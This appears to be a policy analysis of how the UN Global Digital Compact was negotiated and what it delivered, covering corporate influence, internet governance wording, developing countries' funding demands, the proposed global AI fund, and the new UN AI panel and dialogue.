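The best evidence that companies had influence concerns access to UN leaders before the drafting began. Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in 2018 and chose Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and the philanthropist Melinda Gates to chair it. Bot Populi traces his later proposals for digital cooperation to that panel. Cerf worked for Google while he chaired the Internet Governance Forum's Leadership Panel, although he signed the open letter in a personal capacity. These posts gave people with ties to large companies that access, but they do not show that anyone used it to insert or remove a clause.

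In written submissions, the Internet Society asked for "multilateral" to be removed, and Rev 3 left it out. Some governments shared its views, so the change may be due to them. The Internet Society had less success with other requests. Rev 2 planned General Assembly talks on international data rules, which it wanted to limit to cooperation on privacy and data protection. The adopted text instead gives the wider subject to the commission's working group. The Internet Society also failed to save the reference to the NETmundial principles or to remove "with trust" from the clause on data flows.

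The Internet Society is not a good stand-in for Big Tech either. The August statement of concern about the compact from the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism (2024) had 19 signatories. Most manage national internet domains or allocate addresses. Companies such as GoDaddy and Identity Digital also signed, but they sell or manage domain names, and none of the largest platform companies signed. Civil society groups also wanted multistakeholder wording. APC, for example, hoped the compact would strengthen the multistakeholder approach.

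After governments closed the talks in July, companies, like everyone else, had to work through sympathetic states. Gill had told the 2023 session that lobbying governments was an important way to take part. Lobbying favours organisations with money and permanent staff, and it leaves few public records. Companies could plausibly have influenced the compact this way, but no published document shows a company doing so.

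Dennis Redeker of the University of Bremen presented a survey at the same session of about 17,500 Facebook and Instagram users in 41 countries on who should contribute to the compact. Sixty per cent chose technical experts, 35 per cent chose national governments and 20 per cent chose businesses. Respondents also thought that businesses had more say than they should. The survey supports IT for Change's distrust of companies more than its confidence in governments. But it measures opinion, and most respondents could not have known who was influencing the text.

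The adopted compact is mixed evidence of corporate influence. Governments agreed that including everyone fairly means "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", wording that Big Tech would be unlikely to choose if it controlled the text. But they only called on companies to respect human rights and apply the UN's voluntary principles for business. IT for Change had criticised the 2023 policy brief for relying on the same principles, which it considered toothless. Companies benefit from the lack of enforcement, but governments that wanted a non-binding agreement would have written similar provisions without corporate influence.

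### Governments that censor

Critics of a stronger role for states point out that many governments use their power over the internet against their own citizens. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now* contends that Russia talks about sovereignty to avoid being held to account for censorship and surveillance. At the 2023 session, Helani Galpaya of LIRNEasia, a research organisation in Sri Lanka, said that the draft proposals opposed the fragmentation of the internet, but that the UN had no way to hold the country with the world's largest firewall to account. Her objection extended to her own government, which had just proposed an online safety bill that she thought would suppress speech.

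The drafting of the clause on internet shutdowns supports this objection. In Rev 2, governments would have promised that any restriction on internet access or free expression would be lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. They removed these tests during the stage from which they had excluded everyone else. Rev 4 instead contained a weaker promise to follow national legislation that complied with international law. The adopted clause contains neither promise and sets no test for other restrictions, though it commits governments to refrain from shutdowns and from measures that target internet access. A separate clause still rules out restricting the free flow of information in breach of international law.

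IT for Change and its coalition do not defend such governments. Chami wanted the compact to lead to a "human rights-based digital constitutionalism", in which rights would limit both states and companies. It is also fair to reply that the existing system has not prevented censorship. China built its firewall and other governments shut down their networks while multistakeholder bodies were coordinating the internet. Removing the word "multilateral" from a UN text does not help the people affected.

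This reply shows that the present system offers little protection, but it leaves open who would restrain governments if they had more authority. The coalition's answer is a strong role for civil society. Governments controlled that role in the compact negotiations, and in July 2024 they reduced it to almost nothing. Galpaya herself preferred a working multilateral system with significant participation by others. This is close to what the coalition wants, although she had less faith that governments would provide it.

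### The wording in the WSIS+20 outcome

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December as part of the twenty-year review of WSIS, repeats the compact's formula almost word for word. Internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". The section on internet governance does not describe it as multilateral.

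The next paragraph recalls the UN working group that was supposed to recommend how to put enhanced cooperation into practice. It does not revive the group or create a successor, so there is still no institution to carry out the promise made in 2005. Governments also took note of the NETmundial+10 guidelines as a contribution to internet governance, which keeps them available as a reference but does not require anyone to follow them.

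Supporters of the multistakeholder model gained more in practice. Governments had previously renewed the Internet Governance Forum's mandate for limited periods, but now they made it a permanent UN forum with its own secretariat. They also asked it to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Governments would be able to discuss internet policy there, but so would companies, and the forum still has no power to make decisions.

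## What developing countries asked for and what the final text gave them

IT for Change and its coalition also wanted the compact to change who pays for digital development and who owns the results. They asked for public money for internet access and computing power, freedom to support young industries, easier access to technology, and public control of basic digital systems. Gurumurthy and Chami explained most of the reasoning in Bot Populi while governments were negotiating Rev 4.

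### Public money for access and computing

Gurumurthy and Chami objected that Rev 4 relied mainly on private investment to build digital infrastructure in developing countries. They cited 2023 figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, showing that 5 per cent of the world's people had no mobile broadband coverage and another 38 per cent had coverage but did not use it. In Africa, that second group grew between 2014 and 2020 even as networks spread. More than half of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had not met a UN target that a gigabyte of mobile data should cost less than 2 per cent of average monthly income.

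These figures show that a network does little for people who cannot afford to use it. They are weaker evidence against private investment, since private companies built much of the coverage. A government could leave the networks to companies and spend public money on making data and phones cheaper.

Bot Populi names several possible sources of public money, including aid from richer governments and a digital development tax, which Guterres had proposed as a compulsory charge on multinational platform companies. Civil society groups also favour a tax on financial transactions, such as trades in shares and currencies. The Global Digital Justice Forum had raised the digital tax with the co-facilitators before there was a draft. A tax would bring in money every year without repeated appeals to donors. But governments would first have to agree on it, and the United States, where most of the largest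 platforms are based, has long opposed digital taxes that fall mainly on its companies.

Computing power for AI costs even more than connectivity, and Gurumurthy and Chami argue that only Big Tech can keep paying for it. They want publicly funded computing in developing countries and an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. The new institution would build foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems that others adapt to particular tasks, without having to make a profit.

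### Industry, patents and public ownership

The two authors illustrate the case for supporting local industry with a translation model from Meta. The company said the model gave state-of-the-art results in 200 languages, 54 of them African, but its translations were poor in several of these, including Amharic. Two local organisations, Ghana NLP and Lesan, did better. Meta's release still drove investment away from local businesses.

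A government could keep such companies going with grants or public contracts until they were better established. The usual objection is that governments find it hard to withdraw this support, so users may be left with inferior products for years. That is less of a concern when the local product is already better, although one example cannot show how often that happens.

Developing countries have also long asked for technology transfer, in which the owners of a technology give others the knowledge or licences they need to produce it themselves. UN texts usually add "on mutually agreed terms", which allows the owner to refuse. Gurumurthy and Chami wanted the compact to deal with the trade and patent rules that let owners refuse. They argue that Big Tech uses patents to hold back competitors, and that everyone has a right to share in the benefits of science.

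Although they want weaker exclusive rights over AI technology, they also want stronger control over data. They point to public databases of genetic sequences, which drug companies can search anonymously and use to develop patented products. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement, gives countries rights over their genetic resources and a share of the benefits, but the databases make those rights hard to enforce. The two demands are consistent if the aim is to divide the gains more fairly, but they would be difficult to negotiate together, because richer countries could ask for open data in return for looser patent rules.

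The demand for public control concerns digital public infrastructure, such as national identity and payment systems. South Centre (2024) wanted the compact to identify ways of achieving "public ownership of core digital infrastructure". The Zero Draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, did not specify who should own this infrastructure. It recognised "multiple models" and encouraged partnerships with companies. Under this text, a country could own and run its payment system or let a foreign company do both.

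### How far the G77 agreed

The G77 was more diplomatic about the drafts than IT for Change. In February 2024, its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) called the co-facilitators' outline "balanced". Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) lists the bloc among those that wanted a clear reference to WSIS, which IT for Change also wanted.

When the Zero Draft came out, the G77 welcomed its "measurable commitments and concrete deliverables". It also asked the co-facilitators to postpone the first reading so that delegations could consult their capitals and one another. In May, the G77 applauded Rev 1 for being much shorter.

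A short text is easier for a small delegation to negotiate, but IT for Change wanted to add subjects. Gurumurthy and Chami asked for commitments on the rights of workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies in countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines. Governments there may want better conditions for these workers but also fear that the companies would move the work elsewhere. The G77's use of "digital industrialization" suggests that it shared IT for Change's interest in developing industries. It is less clear how hard the bloc pushed for the two taxes or for changes to patent rules.

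### The demands beside the two texts

The table compares the demands with the Zero Draft and the adopted compact. Since neither text is legally binding, "commitment" means a political promise by governments.

| Demand | Zero Draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable internet access | Basic broadband for under 2% of the average income of the poorest 40%; at least 10 Mb/s everywhere (para. 10) | Prices that most people can afford and adequate speeds (para. 11) | Commitment, but without the figures |
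| Public money for networks | New financing mechanisms with development banks and companies (para. 10) | Similar, with "blended" finance added (para. 11) | Commitment to develop mechanisms, with no amount |
| Digital development tax or financial transactions tax | Absent | Absent | Not obtained |
| Freedom to support young industries | Respect for national policies when carrying out the compact (para. 52) | Similar wording (para. 64) | General principle, with no protection from trade rules |
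| Technology transfer | Voluntary and "on mutually agreed terms" (para. 17); support for transfer initiatives (para. 19) | "On mutually agreed terms" (paras 18–21) | Encouragement; owners can refuse |
| More flexible patent rules | Absent | Absent | Not obtained |
| Publicly controlled infrastructure | More investment, especially in developing countries (para. 15) | More investment (para. 17) | Commitment with no amount; ownership left open |
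| Public finance for AI | A voluntary fund with a target of $100 million (paras 50–51) | A request for financing options (para. 63) | Later study |

Blended finance uses public or charitable money to reduce the risk for private investors, for example by covering their first losses. It can pay for a network that is nearly profitable, but it works less well where customers have very little to spend.

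The taxes and patent changes, the demands that would have cost companies or rich countries most, were missing from the start. During the negotiations, developing countries also lost the Zero Draft's figures for prices and speeds, the kind of measurable commitment that the G77 had welcomed. Without those figures, a government can say it has kept its promise when many people still cannot afford to go online.

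### What happened to the AI fund

In the Zero Draft, governments would have asked Guterres to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. It was to open in 2025 with a target of $100 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The money would have paid for training, good data sets, projects supporting the UN's development goals, and enough computing power to run existing AI models on local data. But the draft did not require anyone to contribute, so the fund could have opened with much less.

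The adopted text dropped both the fund and the target. In paragraph 63, governments emphasised the need for more investment in AI capacity, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". They asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took account of his AI advisory body's recommendation for a global AI fund. They wanted the options before the General Assembly's session ended in September 2025.

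Guterres delivered his proposals in July 2025. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers by AI capacity. Those in the lowest tier have few trained people, little computing power, unreliable electricity and usually no national AI strategy. Guterres proposed a fund with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion, which could help a group of these countries reach the next tier in two to four years.

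He was proposing 10 to 30 times as much as the Zero Draft did. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are landlocked, small islands or among the least developed. If the fund divided $100 million equally among them, each would get about $1.1 million, enough for some training and a little equipment. With $3 billion, each would get about $33 million.

The proposed sources were still voluntary. Large technology platforms might donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate and $2 trillion at the higher rate. Guterres also suggested bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that agreed to spend the savings on AI.

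He cited an airline ticket charge as a precedent for the platform donations. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But France and several other countries collect it as a compulsory tax on passengers, so it is better evidence for the digital development tax that IT for Change wanted than for donations from companies.

The United Nations report also supports Gurumurthy and Chami's doubts about private finance. It finds that returns in the two lowest tiers are often too small to attract enough private investment, and calls public investment essential. It gives less support to their plan for publicly funded foundation models. Building a model from scratch is slow and expensive, so the report recommends that countries with little money start by adapting open models. A shared institution like CERN would spread the cost, but poorer countries would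 still need computers and trained staff to use what it produced.

Funding from other sources may not fill the gap. In early 2025, an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, but the UN report warned that several such announcements did not make clear who would pay. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might receive nothing from the recent initiatives.

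In the UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9* nevertheless marks the paragraph's only milestone as "completed". The milestone was to submit the report, which did not require raising any money.

In February 2026, Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, set the fund a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. He also said governments had agreed to form a network for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity-building. In late November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal, and nobody appeared to have publicly pledged money to it. More than two years after the Zero Draft, the fund had not opened, although its target was 30 times higher.

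Governments also postponed decisions on wider digital finance. In the UN's WSIS+20 outcome of December 2025, they acknowledged that public money and development banks had paid for networks in places companies considered unprofitable. But they only asked for a task force to recommend better financing by 2027, "within existing resources".

They also asked UN agencies to set up an AI fellowship for government officials and to look for gaps in their existing training. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some states considered these measures important, while others worried they would duplicate existing work.

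### Verdicts on the compact

Gurumurthy and Chami accused the negotiators of "neoliberal dogma" for expecting markets to provide infrastructure they had not provided before. They were judging Rev 4, but their criticism also applies to the adopted text, because paragraph 63 relies mainly on companies and philanthropists to pay for AI capacity. Singh did not necessarily share their view.

They compared this approach to COVAX, the international partnership that bought Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries. In their view, relying on COVAX left in place the patent rules that kept vaccines scarce. The comparison works well for computing power, which is also scarce and expensive, but less well for openly released AI models, which anyone with suitable computers can copy at little cost.

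South Centre viewed the compact more positively than IT for Change did, valuing it as a truly multilateral agreement. The two views are compatible because developing countries gained a text that they had helped to write and could cite in later negotiations, but no guaranteed money.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation that favours free markets, reports that the wording became vaguer as negotiators sought consensus. The loss of the targets on prices and speeds supports this. The foundation also mentions that civil society groups, including the World Wide Web Foundation and the CyberPeace Institute, criticised the compact's design. Supporters and critics of markets can therefore agree that the compact requires too little of governments, even if they would want different promises from them.

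### The AI panel and the global dialogue

Governments made more progress on the compact's new AI bodies than on finance. In August 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres announced the appointment of the panel's 40 experts, who come from different regions and disciplines, in February 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the panel presented a preliminary assessment on 6 July, warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

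In November, the panel published a brief on AI capacity that is relevant to IT for Change's argument for local industry. According to allAfrica, the panel found that AI models still perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It encouraged countries to test models in their own languages. A government could use such tests to decide which products to avoid, but it would still need money or local companies to develop better ones.

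The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Estonian co-chair reported more than 4,000 participants and 1,500 written submissions. For 111 of the countries present, Guterres later said, it was their first discussion of AI anywhere. He was presumably thinking of separate forums such as the G7's, because the General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one on capacity building.

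Wide attendance at the dialogue meets part of the demand for a more equal say. But Gurumurthy and Chami had complained that the compact did not explain how the UN would weigh competing interests when it consulted companies and others about the new panel. The dialogue, in which companies also take part, has the same problem. Like the Internet Governance Forum, it makes no decisions that a company could block, but this also means a developing country cannot use it to oblige anyone to share technology or money.

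allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists access to AI for developing countries among Guterres's priorities at the meeting. In November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and help for countries that could not apply them alone.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a government should be able to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, and that this should be "a condition of the sale". A country as small as Barbados would probably struggle to win that condition alone, but a group of countries buying together might succeed.

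Governments will hold the second dialogue in New York in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the $3 billion.
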